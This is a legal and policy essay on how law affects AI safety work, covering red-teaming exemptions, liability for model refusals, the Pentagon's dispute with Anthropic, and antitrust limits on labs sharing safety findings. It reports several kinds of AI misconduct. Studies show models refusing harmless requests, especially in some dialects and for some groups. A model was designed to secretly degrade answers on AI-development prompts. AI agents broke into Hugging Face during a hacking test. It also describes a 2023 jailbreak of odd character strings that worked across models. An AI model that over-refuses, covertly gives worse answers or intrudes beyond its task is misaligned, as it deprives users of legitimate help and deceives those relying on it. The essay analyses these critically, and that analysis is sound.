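Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, which can include software. The Copyright Office considers new exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it recommended against one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice. The office found that researchers' main difficulties came from account bans and companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not change, and that some common techniques probably do not violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The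 next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

Terms of service are the most immediate obstacle. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that companies' policies bar researchers from bypassing the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess national security threats. A company that dislikes a finding can close the researcher's account without going to court, leaving her unable to complete or repeat the study.

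Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. They would also promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing such work, and would let an independent body, such as a university, help decide who qualifies. Legal protection alone would do little for a researcher who can no longer use the model. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

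Companies have adopted parts of it. Several developers pay selected researchers to attack particular safeguards. Those researchers have permission, but the company decides what they test. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs such programmes, published standard terms that a company can use to authorise good-faith AI research and agree not to sue over it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in protecting evaluators. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet conditions such as leaving users' data alone and following the company's disclosure procedure. This is close to the protection Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it mainly helps evaluators who already have access from the developer. The US Congress has not enacted a safe harbour for AI researchers.

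Outside researchers can lawfully do some forms of testing, and the company can usually remove the remaining legal risk by giving permission. It cannot do so for abuse images, because it can waive its own terms but not the criminal law. Direct testing for abuse images in the United States is therefore the clearest case of a safety measure that the law forbids outright. Separate pass marks for men and women are just as plainly illegal, but an employer can pursue much the same goal by other means, while a developer has no lawful way to measure how readily its model will generate abuse images.

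### Would exceptions be abused?

If the law allows such tests, offenders may claim to be testers, and defendants have already made similar claims. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a British university lecturer said he had abuse images for academic research. The High Court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possessing them, but told courts to treat the claim with scepticism. In *R v Katigbak* (2011), a Canadian defendant said he had collected hundreds of images over several years for an art exhibition about exploitation. Canada's Supreme Court ordered a new trial and held that the stated purpose must be objectively connected to what the person did.

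Both men could raise the argument because the exception depended on purpose, which anybody can claim after an arrest. Authorisation in advance removes that opportunity, because police who find a man with abuse images can check whether he is on the minister's list. In the United States, Congress has already created a protection of this kind by giving limited immunity to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which handles providers' reports.

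A list of authorised testers does not remove every risk. An authorised employee might copy images, a server might leak, and a generated picture might resemble a real victim, who would have good reason to object that she never consented. These risks justify having few testers and strict rules on storage and deletion. But criminals can already generate the same images with models they run at home, so banning the tests mainly prevents the people trying to fix the models from learning what those models can produce.

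The British scheme may prove weakest in how it treats careless testers. A new offence of breaching the conditions could carry at most a fine, which a large AI company would barely notice. Much will depend on whether the regulations also deny testers who breach the conditions their defence to the ordinary offences, which carry prison sentences.

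## Can a company be penalised because its model refuses?

When testing shows that a model will help with something dangerous, developers usually train it to refuse, meaning to decline all or part of what a user asks. Most refusals carry little legal risk, for much the same reason that a bookshop may choose which books to stock. But in September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon exclude a developer from its systems after the company insisted on limits to how the military could use its model. Three months earlier, customers discovered that the same company planned to deliberately give some of them worse answers.

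The law treats four kinds of refusal differently:

- Refusing a dangerous task. The model will not explain how to make a nerve agent, whoever asks.
- Refusing a topic. The model will not discuss an election or a religion, even when the question is harmless.
- Refusing a class of customer. The provider will not serve children or companies from a certain country, or the model declines because of who the user seems to be.
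- Hidden refusal. The model appears to help but quietly gives a worse answer.

### How often models refuse by mistake

Training a model to refuse teaches it which wording tends to accompany harmful requests. Harmless requests often share that wording, so the model can refuse them by mistake. Several research teams measured these mistakes in 2026 and found that refusals varied with the user's language, dialect and stated identity.

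*Mizan* (2026) tested 27 systems on Iraqi Arabic. One refused ordinary questions in the dialect, such as what the word *khosh* (roughly "good") means, and labelled them prohibited "cyber" content. It refused none of the questions in standard Arabic. The other 26 systems were each asked 190 questions and refused none. Two of them came from the same family as the one that refused but lacked its extra safeguards.

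A model can also refuse more often in English than in another language. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Prompts about race or ethnicity made up 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person". Google's Gemini refused no prompts in either language.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared users who state their identity with users who reveal it through how they write. Models refused more often when users said they were Black. When users wrote in African American English instead, the extra risk of refusal fell to 0.6 percentage points. Phrasing a political request in dialect reduced the refusal risk from 8.2% to almost nothing.

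Refusal rates can also differ with the race of the person in a photograph. Four of the six image-reading models in *VISTA* (2026) rarely refused to answer questions about the person pictured. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of pictures of Asian people and 35.4% of pictures of Black people, often with a statement that it should not judge by appearance. That policy may be sensible, but it applies equally to every group, so it does not justify the difference.

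Refusals on political topics can be just as erratic. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German about Swiss referendums, but only 13% when given the full context. In Romansh, which few Swiss people speak, it refused 54%.

Some of these models are old, and none of the studies followed real customers. Iraqi dialect wrongly triggered refusals, while African American English wrongly prevented them. This looks more like filters reacting to surface wording than hostility towards any group. That matters in court because liability under much of American equality law depends on what the business intended.

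### A filter that blocks one religion

Suppose a provider adds a filter to catch terrorist recruitment. The filter's training examples mention Islam far more often than other religions, so it blocks 6% of harmless questions about Islam, such as what Ramadan is, but only 0.3% of harmless questions about Christianity, such as what Lent is. If each question carries the same independent risk, a Muslim who asks ten questions about her religion has a 46% chance of at least one refusal, while a Christian who asks ten about his has a 3% chance.

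Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans religious discrimination in hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places of public accommodation. In *Noah v. AOL* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued over anti-Muslim abuse in AOL's chat rooms, and a federal court in Virginia held that a chat room was not a place of public accommodation. A chatbot probably falls outside the statute for the same reason.

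California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers all business establishments, including online ones, and sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation. But it generally requires intentional discrimination, and nobody at the company meant to treat Muslims worse. The filter would also block a Christian student writing an essay about Ramadan. The Muslim user would probably lose unless she could show that the company learned of the pattern and kept it because of religion. Ignoring a year of complaints would not prove that, but it would make the company's innocent explanation harder to believe.

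Her claim would be stronger in Britain, where the Equality Act 2010 also prohibits indirect discrimination by service providers. The company would have to show that the filter was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Stopping recruitment is a legitimate aim, but the company would struggle to show that the existing filter was proportionate if a few weeks of retraining would remove most of the mistakes. EU-wide equality law on services covers race and sex but not religion, though the law in Germany and some other countries covers religion too.

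A company faces more legal risk when its model refuses a user because she says she is Black. Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era US federal statute, gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. It covers online businesses, but the claimant must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that she would have received the service if she had been of another race. She could show the second by resending her prompt with only the word for her race changed. Intent is harder to prove because no employee chose the result. British courts do not require a hostile motive for direct discrimination, so the same experiment might be enough in Britain.

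Providers may choose their customers on most other grounds. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese interests, and Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, later barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Corporate ownership is not a protected trait in these statutes, although a provider that rejected every individual with a Chinese surname would be discriminating by race. Protecting children is a strong justification for an age limit.

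### Refusing political questions

A 2021 Texas law bars large social media platforms from censoring users for their viewpoints. It covers only services that people use mainly to post material to one another, which leaves out an ordinary chatbot. Grok is a harder case because it replies publicly to posts on X. But a model that declines to write something has not removed anybody's post, and the provider could claim free-speech protection for that choice under the reasoning in *Moody*.

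State officials can also use consumer law to address the same subject. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft received a demand even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. No law required any of the four companies to produce a ranking. An investigation still costs money, and a company might reasonably conclude that it would have faced one whether its chatbot answered or refused.

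### What the customer paid for

A paying customer's rights depend mostly on the contract. Providers' standard terms usually reserve the right to restrict use, so an isolated refusal is rarely a breach. But if a hospital bought a chatbot for its poisons unit because the seller promised it would answer toxicology questions, and the model refuses to say how much paracetamol damages the liver, the hospital may have a claim. Consumers in Britain and the EU also have statutory rights to digital products that match their description and suit their ordinary purpose. A chatbot that declined half of everyday questions might fail that test.

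A problem similar to the hospital's arose in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, when the general commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. A version that answers specialists more freely is often a better remedy than weakening refusals for everyone.

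### Does section 230 protect refusals?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. It also protects providers from liability when they voluntarily and in good faith restrict access to material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

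Congress wrote this provision in 1996 for companies that removed or filtered existing material. When a model refuses to explain nerve agents, the explanation never exists, so a court might find there was no material to restrict access to. A provider could answer that the knowledge is in the model and the refusal blocks access to it.

The material would also be the company's own product, and the better-known part of section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the federal appeals court for California said that even a company that helped to develop the content can use the good-faith provision. That helps AI providers, though the case concerned fake profiles that a woman's former boyfriend posted.

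Good faith is another limit. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), where a security company's program had flagged a competitor's software as a threat, the same court held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover blocking a rival's program for anticompetitive reasons. A provider would therefore have a reasonable argument for protection if its model refused to discuss nerve agents, but a much weaker one if it refused to help a competitor. No court has settled how the provision applies to a company's own model.

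Section 230 limits liability in lawsuits. It does not oblige anyone, including the government, to keep buying a model that refuses.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By July 2025 Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. National security users had a separate version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

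In autumn 2025 the Department of War demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

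On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. It is also doubtful whether the Act could make a company supply a product on terms it has never offered.

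Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive authority over cases under the 2018 Act.

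Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and that the government had no good reason to think the company would sabotage a new one. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination, a senior Pentagon official had told Amodei in an email about a new contract that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also struck down the wider orders to agencies and contractors, but stressed that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

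Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), opens by tracing the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 Act to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority required no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

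Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote kill switch. The appeals court majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, and found no causal link to Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

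For other developers, the interpretation of "manipulate" matters more than the dispute over two contract clauses. Every developer trains its models to decline some requests. If that training counts as manipulation whatever its purpose, every vendor poses the kind of risk the Act describes, and its position depends on the Secretary's judgement. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the word to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

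Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty matters, because a model that refuses in the middle of an operation could get people killed. It is a strong reason for the department to buy from another vendor, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude on defence work if the department has not first considered narrower measures. Lin found no record that it had done so, though the D.C. Circuit accepted that examining each contractor's uses would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty.

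The 2018 Act designation therefore remains in force, while Lin's ruling has set aside the other. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal her decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic argues that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

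### Worse answers in secret

Anthropic was open about its limits on military use, and both sides knew what they were arguing about. But in June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, page 13 of the card disclosed that Claude would subtly degrade its answers, without telling the user, when prompts seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models.

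According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. He traced the company's justification to recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could speed up the development of their successors. Understanding AI suggested that Anthropic may also have worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

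Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage", Fortune (2026) reports. Yet the court docket shows that Ball had joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon that spring. Within days Anthropic told *Wired* that it would make the safeguards visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

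Secretly giving a poor answer creates legal problems that an open refusal does not. A user who is refused knows that they need another tool, while a user who gets a deliberately poor answer may pay for it, rely on it and spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own work. If the company sells the model as its most capable, secretly reducing its quality looks like a material omission, and a paragraph on page 13 of a technical document would probably not cure it. The exemptions in the FTC's draft policy statement would not help the company much either, because a question about training a language model usually concerns neither cybersecurity nor legally unprotected content.

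Competition law adds another risk. A company may generally refuse to deal with a rival, and providers' terms commonly prohibit customers from using a model to build a competing one, but deceiving rivals can be unlawful. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly partly by misleading software developers into believing that its Java tools would produce programs for any system, when the programs would run properly only on Windows. An AI developer that secretly gave competitors faulty code would be acting similarly. A monopolisation claim would require monopoly power, which is hard to show while several companies sell comparable models, but the FTC can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving a monopoly.

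A respectable argument for concealing refusals is that an attacker can learn from an open refusal where the boundary is and reword his request until it gets through. Banks have similar reasons for not explaining exactly what triggers a fraud alert. If the man who asked about undetectable poisons received a recipe that did not work, his landlord would be safer than if he received a refusal and tried again.

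But filters make mistakes, and a pharmacist who asked a similar question might also receive a false answer and act on it. Hidden refusals make such mistakes very hard to find. *Mizan* identified the Iraqi Arabic fault because the model returned an explicit refusal with a category attached. If the model had given worse answers without saying so, *Mizan* would probably have concluded that it did not understand the dialect. When a provider conceals its refusals, the affected users don't make the complaints that would help it correct them, and they lack the evidence they would need to sue.

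### Penalties for refusing too little

A company that responds by refusing less faces opposing duties. Adam Raine's parents allege in an amended complaint that, before their son's death, OpenAI weakened its rules by telling ChatGPT to stay in conversations about suicide that it had previously been told to refuse. In the Florida suit over another teenager's suicide, the judge let the claims against Character.AI proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions.

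Refusing more often would not always have been safer. A suicidal person whom a model abruptly cuts off may have nobody else to talk to, which is one reason the New York and California laws require a referral to a crisis service. But the suits give providers a financial incentive to refuse. If an answer has a one in ten million chance of leading to a $50 million judgment, it costs the provider $5 on average, far more than a single answer usually earns. A mistaken refusal costs the provider almost nothing, because the user loses a minute and has no claim worth bringing. Litigation therefore pushes providers to refuse too much, which hurts users such as the Iraqi who asks about *khosh*.

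States have begun to sue as well. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No user had asked for the attack, so the suit concerns what a developer must prevent a model from doing on its own initiative, as well as what the model must refuse when asked.

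The Pentagon penalised one developer for insisting on too many limits, and California wants to penalise another for having too few. A provider can meet both demands by giving vetted government users a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and keeping stronger safeguards for everyone else. This fails only when the government customer demands the removal of a limit that the provider thinks should apply to every customer.

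### Which refusals are secure

A company is least likely to be penalised when its model openly refuses a dangerous task. None of the laws discussed here gives users a general right to instructions for a nerve agent, and the lawsuits over deaths give providers a further reason to decline. The main exceptions are when the company promised the service in a contract and when the buyer is a government. A government can take its business elsewhere and, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, can also take further action against the company.

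Refusing a topic is also lawful in most of the United States if the provider treats every user alike. In Britain, providers must justify a filter that mainly affects one religion or ethnic group, so the safe course is to measure mistaken refusals by language and group and correct large gaps. Providers may exclude customers because of their line of business or corporate ownership, and often because of their age. They may never exclude people because of their race or, in California and Britain, their religion.

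The law on hidden refusals is unclear, and the company's legal risk depends on whom they target. If a model secretly refuses to help someone build a weapon, the company has a plausible safety justification, and few plaintiffs would be sympathetic. If it secretly refuses to help AI researchers, the refusal also protects the company's own business, so a judge would have good reason to doubt that safety was the main purpose.

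## May competing labs share safety findings and test each other's models?

A prompt that gets round one model's refusals often works on its competitors' models too. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found strings of odd characters that made freely available models comply with harmful requests, and many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT. A lab that discovers such a weakness can fix only its own model, or it can also tell its rivals. Labs that keep quiet often blame antitrust law, which subjects cooperation between rivals to scrutiny.

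### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so two labs that independently decide to test for the same danger don't break it, even if each knows what the other is doing.

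Courts mostly judge agreements between rivals by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, mainly those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without considering the justification. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of labs that promise not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research. A court could treat that promise as ordinary price fixing.

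Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

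Antitrust law counts safety as a benefit only in a limited way. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defense because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. Labs could therefore argue that testing each other's models produces better models, but not that the public is safer when they compete less.

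The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases. Private companies and customers can also sue, and they can recover three times their losses.

### How courts judge an exchange of information

Competitors exchange information constantly, through trade associations, conferences and standards bodies. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not illegal per se, because they can make a market work better. But an exchange may be evidence of a secret agreement on prices, or may itself be an illegal restraint on competition, because rivals who know each other's business compete less hard.

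The second kind of violation occurred in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969). Makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. The Court found that these exchanges kept prices steady in a market dominated by a few large companies, even though the box makers had not agreed to charge the same prices.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), where oil companies had shared salary data, a federal appeals court considered how current the data were, how specific they were, and whether employees could see them too. Published averages from last year do little harm, but employers who privately share next year's pay for a particular job can all avoid outbidding one another. A proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, makes a similar distinction. According to the International Center for Law & Economics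 (ICLE), the software could use a landlord's own data and public data, but not competing landlords' confidential data.

An AI developer risks breaking antitrust law if it shares its prices, release dates, spending plans or customer contracts with competitors. Describing how a model fails is usually harmless, but it is hard to do without revealing commercial information if nobody outside the company knows about the model.

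### Four exchanges

Publishing a vulnerability carries the least antitrust risk. If a lab publicly describes a prompt that defeats its model's refusals, along with the repair, customers and small competitors learn of it at the same time as large rivals, and nobody has agreed to anything. The lab might warn its rivals a few weeks earlier so that they can repair their models first, as software companies have done for decades. Antitrust law does not forbid such a warning, but the lab should not hint that it will delay its next product if others do the same.

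A private warning about a dangerous capability needs more care. If a lab finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that the ability appeared after a particular kind of training, a rival planning similar training would want to know. But the warning also reveals that the lab has a stronger model, roughly how it built it, and perhaps when it will go on sale. The lab can reduce the legal risk by describing only the danger and the test that exposes it, leaving out dates and commercial plans, and writing to the rival's safety staff instead of its product managers. Each company must then decide independently how to respond.

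Some competing labs already share safety findings. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) describes an information-sharing agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry nonprofit he directs: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including those related to biological and nuclear weapons. Some forms of private warning are lawful, but the legal risk is much greater if the companies go on to discuss delaying a release.

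Joint testing of unreleased models gives a rival more information than a warning does. The tester learns what the model can do before customers do, and may adjust its own prices or launch date in response. The companies can limit this advantage by using a separate team of testers, sending the results only to the model's owner, and publishing them after release. They can also hire a neutral tester. If neither company promises to wait for the results or act on them, the arrangement doesn't restrict either company's output and would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, though no court has considered such a case.

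The fourth exchange concerns distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but American labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing it on an industrial scale, against the labs' terms of service. Suppose three providers each investigate any account that sends more than 10,000 similar requests a day. A competitor that sends 8,000 to each collects 24,000 answers a day without triggering an investigation. If the providers compared payment details and network addresses, they would see that the three accounts belonged to one customer. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* also lists hashed prompts as useful data. These are codes that match when the original texts are identical, so providers can compare requests without showing them to each other.

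The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1925, *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States*. Cement makers guaranteed builders a price for the cement a particular job required, and some builders signed contracts with several makers for the same job to get extra cement cheaply. The makers exchanged details of these contracts to catch those builders. The Court held that the makers could lawfully share information to protect themselves from fraud. Providers that compare accounts to detect distillation have a good argument that they are doing the same, as long as they leave out what ordinary customers buy and pay.

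The law is much less clear on what they may do next. Each provider can ban the account on its own. If they agree to ban it together, a plaintiff could call this a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn per se. The copier may also be a competitor whose cheaper model might be good for customers. The providers could answer that they are only enforcing their terms against someone who broke them, but no court has settled whether that answer is good enough.

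Privacy law also limits the fourth exchange. If the Stored Communications Act applies, providers may compare account details but generally not prompts, unless they must disclose a prompt to protect their own rights or property. That exception might cover the prompts of someone copying a provider's model, but not those of an innocent customer whose account looked suspicious.

### Is antitrust law what stops them?

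The best evidence that the law deters cooperation is Meserole's oral testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. He said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported that three members were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying. The two accounts are compatible, since the companies may have been willing to compare signs of copying but not to plan a response.

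Distillation is a useful test of whether the law keeps labs from cooperating, because the other explanations are weak here. All the labs lose from distillation, so even rivals have a reason to work together. They could compare lists of suspicious network addresses with almost no effort and without revealing trade secrets about how to train a model. If they still have not discussed a joint response, their lawyers' advice is a plausible reason.

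The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025 is weaker evidence. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes. Both companies tested only released models, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators is "potentially" the reason.

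There are simpler explanations. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5, and giving Anthropic an early look would have shown a direct competitor its most important product of the year. Released models were also easier to test, because both companies already sold access to them. Relations were poor too. *Wired* reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms, though it said it would continue to allow safety evaluations. Testing also takes engineers and computing power away from a company's own next model, which is a serious drawback when, as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson observed in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), new models appear almost weekly.

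The law has not stopped every exchange involving an unreleased model either. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others a preview of its Mythos model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, although they have also invested in it or agreed to. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that some antitrust experts saw a risk under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Anthropic went ahead, which suggests that a company can tolerate the risk when it has a strong enough reason to share.

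Much of the evidence that the law deters labs from cooperating comes from people who want it changed. The Forum's members fund it and would benefit from more freedom to talk to each other. The *Just Security* article, written by people who developed a legislative proposal on the subject, reports that lab employees at off-the-record meetings often blame in-house lawyers, which nobody else can check. The article also acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, likewise says that companies cannot cooperate adequately without raising liability concerns. But it also reports that in February 2026 the government had no timeline for a planned centre where AI companies could exchange warnings, so some exchanges may be missing only because nobody has organised them.

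Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Miller may well be right about the law, but that may not change how companies behave. A company lawyer gets little credit for approving a harmless exchange, but approving an illegal one may cost the company three times its customers' losses. A researcher who wants to warn another lab will therefore usually be refused or wait several weeks for approval.

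### The missing guidelines

Until recently, that lawyer could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would assess joint projects and defined "safety zones" for projects they would not normally challenge. One covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered research collaborations if at least three other independent groups were capable of similar research.

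The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 without replacing them. They said the document was out of date, did not address technologies such as AI, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. Two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Ferguson, dissented. Holyoak warned that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark". Ferguson later became chair.

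The withdrawal did not change the Sherman Act, and AI labs may have lost less than they suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic together would probably exceed the 20% limit of the market-share zone in any market that a court was likely to define. They might have qualified for the research zone, with Google, Meta and xAI as the other groups, but all six members of the Forum together probably would not. The zones never applied to per se violations, and they did not bind private plaintiffs. The labs mainly lost an official statement that many collaborations are good for competition, and a method that their lawyers could follow.

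In a separate 2014 policy statement, which survived the withdrawal, the agencies said that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The statement covers technical details such as network addresses and the signatures of malicious software, so it offers some support for comparing the accounts of suspected copiers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that the statement does not adequately cover prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or tampering with training data. A 2015 statute also protects some sharing of information about traditional cyber threats.

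On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance. They asked which kinds of collaboration and which new technologies it should cover, and later moved the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May, as Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) announced. Many of the comments asked for safe harbours but disagreed about who should qualify:

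- Competitive Enterprise Institute wants one specifically for AI safety and cybersecurity. It would exclude agreements on price or output and the exchange of sensitive information that a project does not need.
- ICLE wants the 20% threshold back, a 25% threshold for research, and protection for companies that share information about cyber threats. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) also defends the old safety zones.
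- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), wants protection to depend on market power and concentration as well as on the type of project. It says that uncertainty hurts start-ups most. Its test might exclude the largest labs, whose models pose the most serious risks.
- A group of state attorneys general prefers to judge each case by the market, the information exchanged and the actual effects, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

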